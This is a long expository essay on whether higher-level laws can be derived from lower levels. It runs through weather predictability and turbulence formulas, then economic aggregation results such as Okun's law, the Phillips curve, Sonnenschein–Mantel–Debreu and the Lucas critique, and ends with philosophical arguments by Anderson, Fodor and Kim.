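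Which series applies depends on how the wind's energy is divided among scales. Suppose the energy falls as k^(−p), where k is the number of waves per unit length. *Upscale and downscale error growth* (2017), a set of slides from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, gives a dimensional argument that the time then varies as k^((p−3)/2). With p = 5/3 this gives the 2/3 power, and with p = 3 the time is the same at every scale. In the real atmosphere, p is near 3 for systems thousands of kilometers across and near 5/3 below a few hundred kilometers. Only a few halvings of scale fall in the range where the time is constant, so the sum stays finite.

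Rotunno and Snyder (2008) explain in *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* that critics saw a weakness in the 1969 model because Lorenz had joined equations for two-dimensional flow to an energy distribution with p = 5/3. Later turbulence models with other equations supported his conclusion, but nobody has proved it for the fluid equations. In real air the series has a last term, because viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimeter. If T is one day at 1,000 km and the 2/3 power holds down to one millimeter, T at that scale is about a tenth of a second. Beyond that point, each halving of the error again adds a fixed amount of time to the forecast, but only a fraction of a second. The starting state can still completely determine the later weather, even though a forecaster gains almost nothing from knowing it more precisely.

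### Estimates of the horizon

To estimate the horizon, meteorologists run a model from two almost identical states and measure how long the forecasts take to differ as much as two random days of the same season. In 1966 a group led by Charney reported that errors in an early global model doubled in five days. According to *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025), the familiar figure of two weeks comes from extrapolating that result. In *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, Lorenz (1982) compared ECMWF forecasts for the same days made different numbers of days ahead. He concluded that ten-day forecasts could probably become as good as the seven-day forecasts of the time, and ECMWF has since roughly achieved this.

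Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, ran ECMWF's 9 km model for 20 days from six starting dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they ran one set of ten forecasts whose starting states differed by the amount of uncertainty that current observations leave, and another set with differences a tenth as large. The forecasts in the first set lost all resemblance to one another after 10 to 12 days, and those in the second after 14 or 15. Reducing the starting uncertainty tenfold therefore extended predictability by three to five days. Smaller features became unpredictable sooner. In the second set, those under 200 km across did so in less than three days and those under 1,000 km in less than ten.

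Their results fit a simple equation for the error ε, measured as a fraction of its final size:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

With b = 0, a small error grows exponentially, and halving the starting error extends the forecast by a fixed time. If b is positive, error grows even from a perfect start, because b represents error arriving from smaller scales. Zhang and colleagues needed a positive b to fit their runs, and when they put a far smaller starting error into the fitted equation, the forecast range grew by hours at most. That step extrapolates beyond their runs, and the method treats the model as a perfect copy of the atmosphere. They suspect their limit is somewhat too long, because finer models would contain more fast-growing errors. Other simulations have put the limit at 17 days in middle latitudes and over 20 in the tropics. In everyday forecasting, the smallest eddies may not be the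 main source of error. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined forecasts of two winter storms and found the largest starting errors at the longest wavelengths.

Vonich and Hakim dispute the two-week limit. For 61 dates in 2020, they adjusted the starting state of GraphCast, a neural network trained on past weather, until its forecast matched the recorded weather of the next 32 days as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days, and they argue that such starting states should not exist if small-scale errors limit every forecast to two weeks. But they could find these states only by using the following month's weather. When they fitted just the first 14 days, the advantage over ordinary forecasts disappeared near day 30, about when a good forecast started on day 14 should fail. Part of the adjustment also compensated for GraphCast's faults, since it helped a second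 neural network much less. Networks of this kind also lack the fast growth of small-scale errors that the two-week limit depends on.

### A formula for gusts

Weather models represent missing motions by parameterization, a formula for their average effect. Turbulent mixing near the ground is a simple case. Write the vertical wind as w = ⟨w⟩ + w′ and the humidity as q = ⟨q⟩ + q′, where angle brackets mean the average over a grid square and the prime marks the local departure from it. Departures average to zero, so the upward flow of moisture is

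⟨wq⟩ = ⟨w⟩⟨q⟩ + ⟨w′q′⟩.

The model calculates ⟨w⟩ and ⟨q⟩ but not the last term, ⟨w′q′⟩, which is the moisture that gusts carry upward when rising air is damper than sinking air. Close to the ground, where ⟨w⟩ is nearly zero, gusts carry almost all of the moisture that moves upward. The fluid equations yield an equation for ⟨w′q′⟩, but it contains averages of products of three departures. The equation for those averages contains products of four, and so on without end.

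Modelers cut it short with an assumption. In a scheme that goes back to the German engineer Ludwig Prandtl in 1925, gusts behave like molecules in a gas and carry moisture from damp air to dry at a rate proportional to the contrast:

⟨w′q′⟩ = −K d⟨q⟩/dz, with K = (κz)² |dU/dz|.

Here z is the height, U is the average wind speed, and κz is the distance a gust travels before it blends with its surroundings. The value of κ comes from measurement. In 1968, US Air Force researchers put instruments on a 32-meter tower in flat Kansas farmland, and Joost Businger and colleagues calculated a κ of 0.35 from the data. Later measurements pointed to about 0.40. Modelers also use curves from the Kansas data to raise K over warm ground and lower it over cold ground.

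The assumption sometimes fails. On a hot afternoon, columns of warm air carry heat upward through a layer whose average potential temperature is almost uniform or even increases with height. The same formula applied to heat then gives no upward flow, or a downward one.

The derivation from the lower level, the fluid, is incomplete here because the fluid equations do not supply the proportionality, and no known algebra gets the value of κ from them. Two grid squares with identical averages can also contain different gusts, so the averages alone do not determine how they will change, and even the best possible formula gives only a typical effect. Forecasters have sometimes set aside a number that theory did supply. Wiin-Nielsen (2001), in *On Atmospheric Waves*, recalls that early one-level models moved the longest waves westward far too fast. Theory suggested a value for the correction, but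 forecasters tried several and kept a larger one because it gave the smallest errors.

A defender of reduction can say that the gap lies in the available mathematics rather than in the air, and there is good evidence for this. In 2015 Myoungkyu Lee and Robert Moser simulated the flow between two plates directly from the fluid equations, without parameterization, and found a κ of 0.384. So κ does seem to follow from the fluid equations, although so far people have obtained it only by simulation, as in weak emergence. No such simulation can recover the particular gusts in a forecaster's grid square from their averages. In 1999 modelers began to allow for this by adding randomness to the formulas. ECMWF's first scheme multiplied the parameterized effects by random numbers between 0.5 and 1.5.

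### Predictable averages

Phillips's simulation of 1956 had already shown that a model can be useful without forecasting any particular day. His model had two levels and used Charney's filtered equations, with a heating rate that changed steadily from south to north and stayed constant in time. As Wiin-Nielsen describes, Phillips first let the winds and temperatures develop with no variation from west to east, then added a small random disturbance at every grid point. The disturbances grew into moving waves that broadly resembled real ones. Because these waves grew from random numbers, none of them matched a storm on any date, and Phillips could compare only averages and typical shapes with the atmosphere. In 1963 Joseph Smagorinsky got a similar circulation from fuller equations, starting with air at rest, which is some evidence that the slow weather does not depend on Charney's filter.

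Phillips made a single run of about a month of simulated time, and he had to choose the coefficients for friction and sideways mixing. One run could not show that different random numbers would have given the same averages. Ensemble forecasting, which weather services in Europe and the United States began to use routinely in 1992, allows a more direct test of statistical prediction. Forecasters run a model, typically 50 times, from slightly different starting states that all fit the observations. If rain appears in 15 of the 50 forecasts, they give a 30 percent chance of rain, and they can later check whether it rains on about 30 percent of such occasions. How far the forecasts spread apart also varies from day to day. Palmer illustrates this with Lorenz's three equations, where a small ring of starting states may stay together or spread apart depending on where it begins.

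Small-scale motion can affect averages, however. Palmer shows that adding random noise to the three equations makes the flow stay longer in each direction of rotation, and he attributes some lasting errors in climate models to formulas that leave out randomness.

One of Zhang and colleagues' forecasts for 8 January 2016, made 15 days ahead, showed slightly mild weather in northern Europe, where a severe cold spell occurred, and extreme cold over most of the United States, where temperatures were normal or a little above. But it still had the usual low-pressure centers over the North Atlantic and North Pacific. The derivation of Buys Ballot's rule applies to such a forecast as well as to the real weather, because it uses the typical size and speed of a storm but not its position. The rule can therefore be derived even though chaos stops anyone from calculating far ahead where the storms will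 be.

Lorenz's system is an example. Lorenz had found the rule linking one peak to the next by plotting the computer's output. In 1999 the mathematician Warwick Tucker proved from the three equations that the flow does reduce to a one-variable rule of this stretching kind, using a computer to check many small regions one by one. No comparable proof exists for the averages of the real atmosphere. Climate modelers still obtain them by simulation, with fitted formulas for the motions too small for their grids to capture.

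## Economy-wide rules and the attempt to derive them from individual choices (1936–1976)

Economists have no counterpart to the fluid equations, because their lower level consists of households and firms, and nobody has a reliable law for what any one of them will do. But economists do know something about how these parts combine, since whatever one household spends, another household or a firm receives. In 1936 the English economist John Maynard Keynes used this fact in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* to show that what each household can do alone may be impossible for all of them at once.

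### The paradox of thrift

A household can save more by spending less, and its income stays the same. If all households cut their spending together, shops and employers take in less money and incomes fall. Keynes wrote that every such attempt to save more "will so affect incomes that the attempt necessarily defeats itself".

Suppose that firms invest 100 a year whatever happens, and that households spend 80 percent of their income. Total income equals total spending, so it must be 500, of which households save 100. Now every household decides to save 25 percent. Their spending drops from 400 to 375, which reduces total income to 475. They then spend 75 percent of that, or about 356, and income drops to 456. Income stops falling at 400, a fifth below its original level, where saving 25 percent amounts to 100, the same as before.

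Keynes based the argument on the identity that total saving always equals total investment, which holds because nobody can acquire an asset unless someone produces a new one or someone else gives one up. His conclusion that income falls also depends on investment staying at 100. If the extra saving lowered interest rates enough for firms to invest 125, income would remain at 500. The paradox is therefore most likely in a slump, when firms with idle machines have little reason to buy more.

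Mill had claimed that in society the joint effect of many causes is always the sum of their separate effects. The paradox is a counterexample, but it is not emergent in Broad's sense, because a few lines of arithmetic are enough to derive the outcome from the households' behavior and the rule that spending becomes income. That rule is what Broad called a law of combination. Keynes saw the "vital difference" between the theory of the individual and the theory of the whole in the fact that the first neglects this feedback.

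In the next chapter Keynes treated total consumption as a function of total income. He conceded that the same total employment could produce a different total income if it were distributed differently among industries, but thought this mattered "probably in a very minor degree".

### Okun's law

According to the encyclopedia article *Okun's Law*, President Kennedy's economic advisers were trying in 1962 to persuade him to stimulate the economy. They needed to know how much output the country was losing through unemployment. Okun had fitted his line to 55 quarters of American data from 1947 to 1960. On that line, unemployment fell by 0.3 points for each point of quarterly growth above 1 percent and rose by the same amount for each point below. He also compared unemployment with the gap between actual output and potential output, which is what the economy would produce at 4 percent unemployment.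 According to Clark's *Potential GNP in the United States, 1948-1980*, the official estimate assumed that potential output equaled actual output in mid-1955 and grew by 3.5 percent a year from there. Okun concluded that each point of unemployment above 4 percent went with a loss of about 3 percent of output.

A 3 percent loss of output is more than the loss of one job in a hundred would explain by itself. The American economist Robert Gordon accounted for the difference with an identity in which output is the product of the employment rate, hours per worker, output per hour, the share of people in the labor force, and the population. He put the usual estimate at 2.5 to 3 percent of output per point of unemployment, so employment itself accounts for only a third to two-fifths of the change. The rest comes from the other factors, since in a boom people also work longer hours, produce more per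 hour and enter the labor force. The identity does not explain why these quantities should move together in a fixed proportion.

The proportion differs between countries. Lawrence Ball, Daniel Leigh and Prakash Loungani reported in 2017 that the rule fitted most of the 20 advanced economies they studied, but an extra 1 percent of output reduced unemployment by about 0.15 percentage points in Japan and 0.85 in Spain. The constant has also changed in the United States, where slower growth of productivity and the labor force lowered the output growth needed to keep unemployment level. Between late 2009 and late 2019, output grew by about 2.3 percent a year. Okun's original line implies that unemployment should have risen by about five points over that decade, but it fell by six.

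The slope of Okun's law also failed in the spring of 2020, when output fell by about 8 percent in a quarter. Based on the line, unemployment should have risen by 2.7 points, but it rose by about nine. Many of the lost jobs were in restaurants and shops, where output per worker is low. Then in 2023 and 2024 output grew by nearly 3 percent a year while unemployment rose from 3.5 to 4.1 percent, partly because immigration had enlarged the labor force. Economists can still use the law as a rough guide to ordinary recessions if they keep re-estimating it.

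### Phillips's curve

A. W. Phillips, a New Zealand-born economist in London (not the Phillips who simulated the atmosphere), looked for a rule linking unemployment to wages. Phillips (1958), in *The Relation between Unemployment and the Rate of Change of Money Wage Rates*, sorted the years 1861 to 1913 in Britain into six groups by unemployment rate and averaged the wage growth in each. Averaging helped because, at a given unemployment rate, wages rose faster when unemployment was falling than when it was rising. The curve he drew through the averages is

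wage growth = 9.638 × U^(−1.394) − 0.900,

where U is the percentage unemployed and wage growth is in percent a year. It gives 8.7 percent at an unemployment rate of 1 percent, 2.8 at 2 percent, 0.1 at 5 percent and −0.5 at 10 percent.

Phillips then applied the curve to years he had not used in fitting it. From 1925 to 1929, unemployment averaged 10.94 percent and wages fell by 0.60 percent a year, while the curve gives a fall of 0.56 percent. For 1955, 1956 and 1957, the curve gives increases of 6.8, 8.0 and 5.2 percent, and wages rose by 6.9, 7.9 and 5.4 percent. The 1950s match is less impressive than it looks, because Phillips related wages to unemployment seven months earlier, a delay he introduced after seeing that the unadjusted points formed a loop around the curve.

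He also said when the rule should fail. Suppose competition for workers raises wages by 3 percent a year, productivity grows by 2 percent, and imports make up a fifth of national income. Prices rise more slowly than wages unless import prices rise by more than 13 percent a year. Above that rate, workers need larger raises to keep up with the cost of living. In 1951, after a jump in import prices, wages rose by 10.5 percent, twice what the curve gives.

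Phillips explained the curve informally from the lower level. Firms bid against one another for staff when unemployment is low, and workers resist wage cuts even when it is high. This explains why the curve slopes downward and flattens out, but the values 9.638 and 1.394 came from the data, as κ did in the formula for gusts.

The curve implied that prices would be stable at an unemployment rate a little under 2.5 percent if productivity grew by 2 percent a year. Other economists converted wage growth into price inflation by assuming that firms add a fixed markup to their costs. According to Humphrey (1986), many then read the curve as a lasting trade-off that let a government choose its combination of inflation and unemployment.

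The original curve later failed to match wage growth. In 1975 about 4 percent of British workers were unemployed, for which the curve gives a wage increase of 0.5 percent, but wages rose by more than 20 percent. Import prices had soared, so Phillips could have claimed an exception for that year. But the curve was also far off in mid-2023, when unemployment was again near 4 percent and British pay was rising by almost 8 percent a year.

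### Gorman's condition

Rules such as Keynes's consumption function use totals, and a total can stay the same while its distribution changes. Suppose a government takes 100 from a household that spends 90 percent of any extra income and gives it to one that spends 50 percent. The first household spends 90 less and the second spends 50 more, so total consumption falls by 40 although total income is unchanged. Total income therefore doesn't determine total consumption, and a description of this economy that uses only those two totals cannot be closed. Supervenience still holds, because the incomes and spending habits of all the households together determine total consumption.

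The British economist W. M. Gorman worked out in 1953 when the distribution stops mattering. Let household i have income mᵢ and buy an amount xᵢ of some good. Total purchases depend only on prices and total income, however the income is divided, if and only if every household's purchases have the form

xᵢ = aᵢ + b mᵢ,

where aᵢ and b may depend on prices and b is the same for everyone. Adding up over households gives a constant plus b times total income. Households may start from different levels of spending, but each must spend an extra dollar in the same way, with the same share going to bread, rent and every other good. Household surveys have contradicted this since the 19th century, when the German statistician Ernst Engel found that poorer families spend a larger share of their income on food.

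Keynes's function can still work if the distribution of income rarely changes. If the two households always split any extra income equally, total consumption rises by 70 for every extra 100, and an economist could discover this from the totals alone. The rule depends on an assumption about the state of the economy, much as the gas law depends on molecules being equally likely to move in any direction. The economic assumption is less secure, because taxes and benefits exist partly to change the distribution.

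### What survives in total demand

In the early 1970s economists asked what they could still derive about the whole economy if they dropped Gorman's condition and assumed only that each person is rational. In the standard theory a rational consumer ranks all bundles of goods consistently, prefers more to less, and buys the best bundle she can afford. The simplest economy has n goods and no production. Each consumer starts with some goods, sells them at market prices and spends the proceeds. Her excess demand for a good is the amount she wants minus the amount she started with, and the economy is in equilibrium when consumers' excess demands add up to zero for every good.

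Three properties of individual excess demand also hold for total excess demand. Total excess demand changes continuously with prices. It stays the same if all prices double, because the value of everyone's possessions doubles too. And multiplying the excess demand for each good by its price and adding the results gives zero, because people spend exactly what they earn. This last property is called Walras's law, after the French economist Léon Walras.

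Hugo Sonnenschein raised the question in 1972, and Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu completed the answer in 1974. Debreu showed that for any function with the three properties, and any range of prices that keeps every relative price some distance above zero, there are n rational consumers whose excess demands add up to exactly that function throughout the range. Wong (1997), in *Excess demand functions, equilibrium prices, and existence of equilibrium*, extended the result to larger sets of prices, including zero prices.

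A rational consumer who buys bundle A when she could have afforded B will not buy B when she could still afford A. Total demand can lack this consistency even when every consumer has it. As the price of a good increases, total demand for it may rise, fall, and rise again, and several different sets of prices may balance supply and demand.

In *Individual Excess Demands*, Chiappori and Ekeland give a short proof for smooth functions that shows why. With three goods, Walras's law means that the excess demands for two of them determine the third, so each person's excess demand at given prices can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet. Specifying how well off a consumer is at every set of prices fixes the direction of her arrow but not its length, because many different preferences fit the same specification. Suppose three consumers have arrows that point in directions spread all the way around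 the sheet. At every set of prices, the lengths can be chosen so that the arrows add up to the required total while each consumer remains rational, just as three people pulling on ropes tied to one ring can move it in any direction by adjusting how hard each pulls. With n goods, the same construction needs n consumers.

Every price change also redistributes income. If wheat goes up by a dollar a bushel, a farmer who sells 100 bushels gains 100 dollars and the buyers lose 100 dollars. When the farmer and the buyers spend extra income differently, as in the example of the two households, total demand can move in ways that no single consumer's demand would.

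Part of the theory still holds, including a theorem given in Debreu's *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium* (1975). It states that an equilibrium exists if total excess demand is continuous, obeys Walras's law, has a lower bound, and becomes unbounded as any price approaches zero. But Debreu noted that the theory would completely explain an economy's state only if it allowed a single equilibrium. Economists had settled for a weaker result, that for all but a negligible set of starting endowments, the number of equilibria is finite and each shifts smoothly if the endowments change slightly. When there are several equilibria, the theory does not determine which one the economy will reach.

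### Two replies

The consumers in the theorem can be invented, so it does not show that real households' demands add up to something arbitrary. Evidence about tastes and incomes might still reveal some order. Assuming that people are alike in one respect is not enough. Abu Turab Rizvi, an economist quoted in Vienneau (2013), notes that the arbitrariness remains even under assumptions that seem to favor orderly demand. It disappears if everyone has the same preferences and also divides spending among goods in the same proportions at every income, which Rizvi calls "an extremely special situation".

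The German economist Werner Hildenbrand argued in 1983 that differences in income could help. Suppose that all households have the same tastes and that a household with income m buys an amount x(m) of a good. If the price p rises, its purchases change at the rate

dx/dp = s − x (dx/dm).

The term s measures the effect of switching to other goods and is never positive. The last term appears because a higher price makes the household poorer. If people buy less of a good as they get richer, dx/dm is negative, and a higher price could increase purchases. But x (dx/dm) is half the rate at which x² changes with income. If incomes are spread evenly from zero to some maximum M, and a household with no income buys nothing, the average of x (dx/dm) over all households is x(M)²/(2M), which cannot be negative. Total demand therefore falls when the price rises, even if some households buy more.

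Hildenbrand's result depends on the spread of incomes, because rationality alone is not enough to produce it. The result also holds for any distribution in which higher incomes are never more common than lower ones. Real distributions usually peak above the lowest incomes, so he later assumed instead that purchases vary more among richer households than among poorer ones. He found support for this assumption in British and French surveys. His result does not conflict with the Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, because he took incomes as given, whereas in the theorem they depend on prices.

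Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin replied in 1996 that the theory has testable consequences if economists also observe individual incomes. Suppose that in one year apples cost 2 and loaves cost 1, Ann spends her income of 12, and the whole economy has 10 apples but only 3 loaves. She can buy at most 3 loaves, so she must buy at least 4.5 apples. In another year apples cost 1 and loaves cost 2, she again spends 12, and there are 3 apples and 10 loaves. She must then buy at least 4.5 loaves. Whatever she bought in either year would cost at most 10.5 at the other year's prices. In each year, she could therefore have bought the other year's bundle and had money left over, but she chose something else. No consistent preferences allow this, and an economist can detect the contradiction without knowing what she bought.

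*General equilibrium same as it ever was* (2012) quotes Rizvi as accepting that Brown and Matzkin's restriction "can conceivably be refuted". But the test uses information about individuals, so it does not restore a rule that economists could state using only economy-wide totals.

### The Lucas critique

The Phillips curve had a different weakness. Workers and employers who expect prices to rise will agree on higher wages, as Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in the late 1960s. A simple version of their argument is

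inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5).

Suppose people have long expected 2 percent inflation. The data then lie on a stable line, with 2 percent inflation when unemployment is 5 percent and 3 percent inflation when unemployment is 3 percent. A government that trusts the line may decide to hold unemployment at 3 percent and accept one extra point of inflation. In the first year, inflation is 3 percent, as planned. If people then expect last year's rate to continue, inflation rises to 4 percent in the second year and 5 percent in the third. By the fifth year it is 7 percent and still rising. Letting unemployment return to 5 percent stops the rise but leaves inflation at 7 percent.

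Robert Lucas took this argument further in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People who understood the government's policy would expect inflation to rise by a point each year, rather than stay at last year's rate. Under the equation, inflation would then have to be a point higher than they expected. If they expected inflation correctly, unemployment would stay at 5 percent. The way people form expectations can therefore change, just as the original curve can.

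Lucas illustrated the point with a model of sellers in many separate markets. Each seller sees the price of her own good but cannot tell whether it has risen because demand for that good has grown or because all prices are rising. She should produce more only in the first case. Her best guess attributes a fraction θ of any unexpected price rise to her own market, where

θ = τ²/(σ² + τ²).

Here τ² is the variance of prices between markets and σ² is the variance of the general price level. If they are equal, θ is one-half. If an erratic government makes σ² nine times as large as τ², θ falls to one-tenth, and output responds only a fifth as much to a surprise. So the slope of the relation between inflation and output depends on policy. Lucas had tested this in 1973 with data from 18 countries. He estimated that about 90 percent of an unexpected rise in spending went into output in the United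 States, and about 1 percent in Argentina, where prices were far more erratic. Spending was highly volatile only in Argentina and Paraguay, so most of the support came from those two countries.

The model also explains why simulations had appeared to refute Friedman and Phelps. If high inflation in one year tends to persist into the next, an economist who fits the equation to past data will find an apparent long-run tradeoff between inflation and output, even though a permanent rise in inflation has no lasting effect on output in the model.

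The same problem arises with an investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of such credits by assuming that firms expected any change to be permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas considered a credit that firms know is usually absent for five years and then available for one. With a 14 percent cost of capital and 15 percent depreciation, introducing the credit would increase the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times the increase given by Hall and Jorgenson's method. He assumed that firms adjust within a year and thought a more realistic delay would reduce the figure somewhat.

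Lucas accepted that the large statistical models made good short-term forecasts, but he objected to using the same equations to compare long-run policies. Forecasters repeatedly adjusted the equations to fit recent errors and made little use of data from before 1947. Both practices are sensible if the coefficients drift.

Later estimates support the role he gave to expectations but leave the slope uncertain. Jonathon Hazell and colleagues (2022) compared American states, whose residents share a central bank and so probably have similar long-run expectations about its policy. They found that unemployment had only a small effect on inflation even in the early 1980s, and concluded that inflation fell then mainly because people came to expect a different policy. In the year to June 2023, American inflation fell from 9.1 to 3.0 percent while unemployment stayed near 3.6 percent, which a curve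 with fixed expectations cannot produce. Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attributed most of the earlier rise in inflation to energy prices, food prices and shortages, with tight labor markets becoming more important later. Pierpaolo Benigno and Gauti Eggertsson instead argued in 2023 that the curve becomes steep when job vacancies outnumber unemployed people.

### Why economists wanted microfoundations

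After Lucas, many economists concluded that a model for judging policy should start from things that a policy change doesn't affect, usually people's preferences and firms' technology. They would use these to derive how households and firms respond to each policy, then derive the behavior of the whole economy from those responses. Such derivations are called microfoundations.

The Sonnenschein–Mantel–Debreu theorem, completed only two years before Lucas's paper appeared, shows how little economists can derive in the second step. If they assume Ann is rational and know her preferences and expectations, they can predict how she will respond to a policy. But assuming that everyone is rational places almost no restriction on how total demand will respond to prices, unless economists also specify how preferences and possessions are distributed. A model with microfoundations can therefore give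 definite predictions only if its builders add assumptions about the distribution, and these need the same scrutiny as the old economy-wide equations. Many builders avoided the problem by giving the whole economy the preferences of one household, a shortcut that critics soon attacked.

It is also unclear whether Lucas's argument favors the individual level. He argued that economic models consist of people's best decisions, and that those decisions depend on what people have to forecast, so a change of policy changes the models. This rules out any relation that changes with policy, whether it describes one person or a nation. Lucas's first example is a single consumer. An economist who watches her for years can find a rule that links her spending to her past income. If the government starts to supplement her income in a pattern she understands, the rule gives wrong forecasts, even though it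 describes only one person. Keynes's identity between saving and investment, by contrast, describes the whole economy and holds under every policy.

The best reason to derive economy-wide rules from individual choices is that a new policy has no past data. Lucas used the firm's costs and expectations to estimate the effect of a temporary tax credit before anyone had observed one operating under a known rule. But he also wrote that if governments changed their rules openly, economists might learn from past data how the coefficients vary with policy, and his comparison of countries was a start. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes another method, which keeps an existing economy-wide model and changes only how expectations form, so that people in the simulation anticipate the policy's consequences.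 This meets Lucas's objection about expectations without deriving the other equations from individual choices, but those equations may still change when policy does.

Lucas's critique can also apply to models built from individual choices. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* discusses an argument by Thomas Cooley, Stephen LeRoy and Neil Raymon that it applies to the method Lucas himself developed with Thomas Sargent. People who know that governments sometimes change their rules will allow for a change before it happens, so a new rule is never the complete break that the method assumes. Grossman proposed modeling the policymakers' choices as well. This may improve forecasts, but once the model predicts which policy the government will adopt, an adviser can no longer treat that policy as a free choice.

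## Arguments for and against independent higher-level laws (1966–2007)

While Lucas was urging economists to derive economy-wide rules from individual choices, some physicists and philosophers were arguing that a science does not have to be derived from the one below it. The American physicist Philip Anderson made the best-known case in *More Is Different* (1972). He objected to the idea that only particle physicists and a few others do fundamental research, while everyone else applies the laws they find.

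Anderson accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including brains. But he denied that someone who knew those laws could work out the rest of the world from them. "Psychology is not applied biology," he wrote, "nor is biology applied chemistry." He thought scientists need new concepts and laws at each level, and that finding them takes as much creativity as it did at the level below.

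### Broken symmetry

His main example begins with ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with a nitrogen atom at the top and three hydrogen atoms at the base. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively charged, so the pyramid has a negative end and a positive end. But the laws that govern the molecule are the same for the pyramid and its upside-down version, and quantum mechanics implies that a state that never changes must be as symmetrical as the laws. The nitrogen atom slips through the triangle of hydrogens and back about 30 billion times a second. The only unchanging state is an equal combination of the two pyramids, which has no negative or positive end.

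Larger molecules stop flipping, so a sugar molecule, which has about 40 atoms, keeps its left- or right-handed shape indefinitely. Living things make sugar of only one hand, whereas a chemist who makes it from simple ingredients gets equal amounts of both. Some crystals have a positive and a negative end. Reversing the whole crystal would leave its energy unchanged, but no ordinary disturbance could do this even in the age of the universe. A large object can therefore stay in a state less symmetrical than the laws governing its atoms. Physicists call this broken symmetry.

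Anderson thought the most spectacular case was superconductivity, in which a cold metal loses all electrical resistance. By his count, physicists had every law they needed for 30 years before anyone explained it. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957, with a theory in which electrons in the metal form pairs. The delay is good evidence that knowing the laws is not enough in practice. But their theory starts from electrons and the vibrations of the metal's atoms, so it is also a derivation from the lower level. Physicists had lacked the idea of pairing, much as Richardson had lacked Charney's choice of scale.

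Sugar illustrates a different limit. The laws of physics permit its left- and right-handed forms equally, so no calculation from those laws alone could show which form living things use. That depends on the history of life on Earth. This history is also a fact about atoms, so the parts still determine the whole if one counts their past or present arrangement as well as their laws.

### Gresham's law

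The American philosopher Jerry Fodor, in *Special Sciences* (1974), argued that some higher-level laws would resist reduction to physics even if calculation were no obstacle. He accepted that every event in economics or psychology is also a physical event, but denied that every *kind* of event in those sciences matches a kind in physics, a match that reduction in Nagel's sense appears to require. Deriving a higher-level law "S₁ brings about S₂" from the physical law "P₁ brings about P₂" requires two bridge principles, one matching S₁ with P₁ and the other matching S₂ with P₂.

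Fodor's example was Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. In 1965 the United States replaced the silver in its dimes and quarters with copper and nickel. People spent the new coins and kept the old ones, and within a few years silver coins had almost vanished from circulation. To derive Gresham's law from physics, someone would have to state what all monetary exchanges have in common physically. But people can pay with strings of shell beads, dollar bills or signed checks, so the physical description would be a long list of unrelated items. Fodor imagined "an immortal econophysicist" who completes the list at the end of time. Even that list would not be a law of nature, because it would leave out all the other things people could have used as money.

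Fodor used an example to answer the possible objection that a list can appear in a law too. Sunlight on green plants produces carbohydrate, and friction produces heat, but nobody thinks it is a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction produces either carbohydrate or heat.

His account also explains why higher-level laws have exceptions even though, he assumed, the laws of physics have none. Each physical form of S₁ has its own physical consequences. If one form leads to something that is not a form of S₂, the higher-level law fails there, and physics can explain why.

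Unlike Anderson's, this argument is about what can be derived in principle. Broad's archangel could follow every atom of silver in 1965 and predict which coins would end up in drawers. But its calculation would not group those events with what happened to debased coins in Tudor England, and Gresham's law is about the whole group.

Multiple realization alone does not establish this. Many different arrangements of molecules can have the same temperature, but they all share a mean energy, so Nagel's bridge law holds. Fodor must also claim that the physical forms of money have nothing relevant in common, which is plausible.

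The conclusion also depends on which lower level is meant. If two coins buy the same goods but one contains more valuable metal, anyone who notices will prefer to pay with the other. Economists can therefore derive Gresham's law directly from people's choices, whatever the money is made of, even if nobody can derive it from physics.

### Kim's two replies

Fodor applied the same reasoning to psychology. Hilary Putnam had pointed out in 1967 that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state must find one state that mammals, reptiles and octopuses all share. Jaegwon Kim, in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), replied that philosophers had not fully worked out the argument's implications. He argued that even if pain has no single physical basis across all creatures, it may have one in humans and another in reptiles, so scientists could match psychological states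 with physical ones separately for each type of creature.

Kim also doubted that general laws could hold for a kind whose members differ greatly in physical makeup. The encyclopedia article *Nonreductive Physicalism* gives his example of jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample in a geologist's test happens to be jadeite, the results are no guide to nephrite. Similarly, if human pain and octopus pain differ physically, studying one should teach us nothing about the other. Kim concluded that such psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds". McClamrock quotes this phrase in *Emergence Unscathed* and rejects the conclusion.

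Money is evidence against Kim's general claim. In 1862 the United States government began issuing paper dollars that it would not exchange for gold, and gold coins soon went out of circulation in most of the country. Someone who knew only that bad coins drive out good ones could have predicted this, although paper has little in common with debased silver. Kim's doubt is still useful because it raises the question of why physically different things should behave alike. Different kinds of money do so because of people's choices, and nothing comparable connects the two minerals called jade.

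His other reply is that if a physical state is enough to produce an effect, a higher-level state that depends on it seems to play no part in causing that effect. In *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, Christian List and Peter Menzies discuss an experiment at Caltech in which Richard Andersen and colleagues recorded neurons in monkeys that were planning to reach for one of eight targets. A program used the firing rates to predict the correct target 67.5 percent of the time, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing. Many different firing patterns produce the same average rate, so the same intention can correspond to many patterns. Kim's principle implies that the particular firing pattern, not the intention, causes the reach.

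List and Menzies answer that a cause is whatever makes a difference. In relevantly similar situations, the effect must occur when the cause is present and not occur when it is absent. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a crimson target. Crimson was enough to make it peck, but it would also have pecked at scarlet. The target's redness therefore made the difference. Similarly, if the monkey would have made the same reach with a slightly different firing pattern behind the same intention, the cause is the intention rather than the exact pattern. If the exact pattern does affect the outcome, both can be causes.

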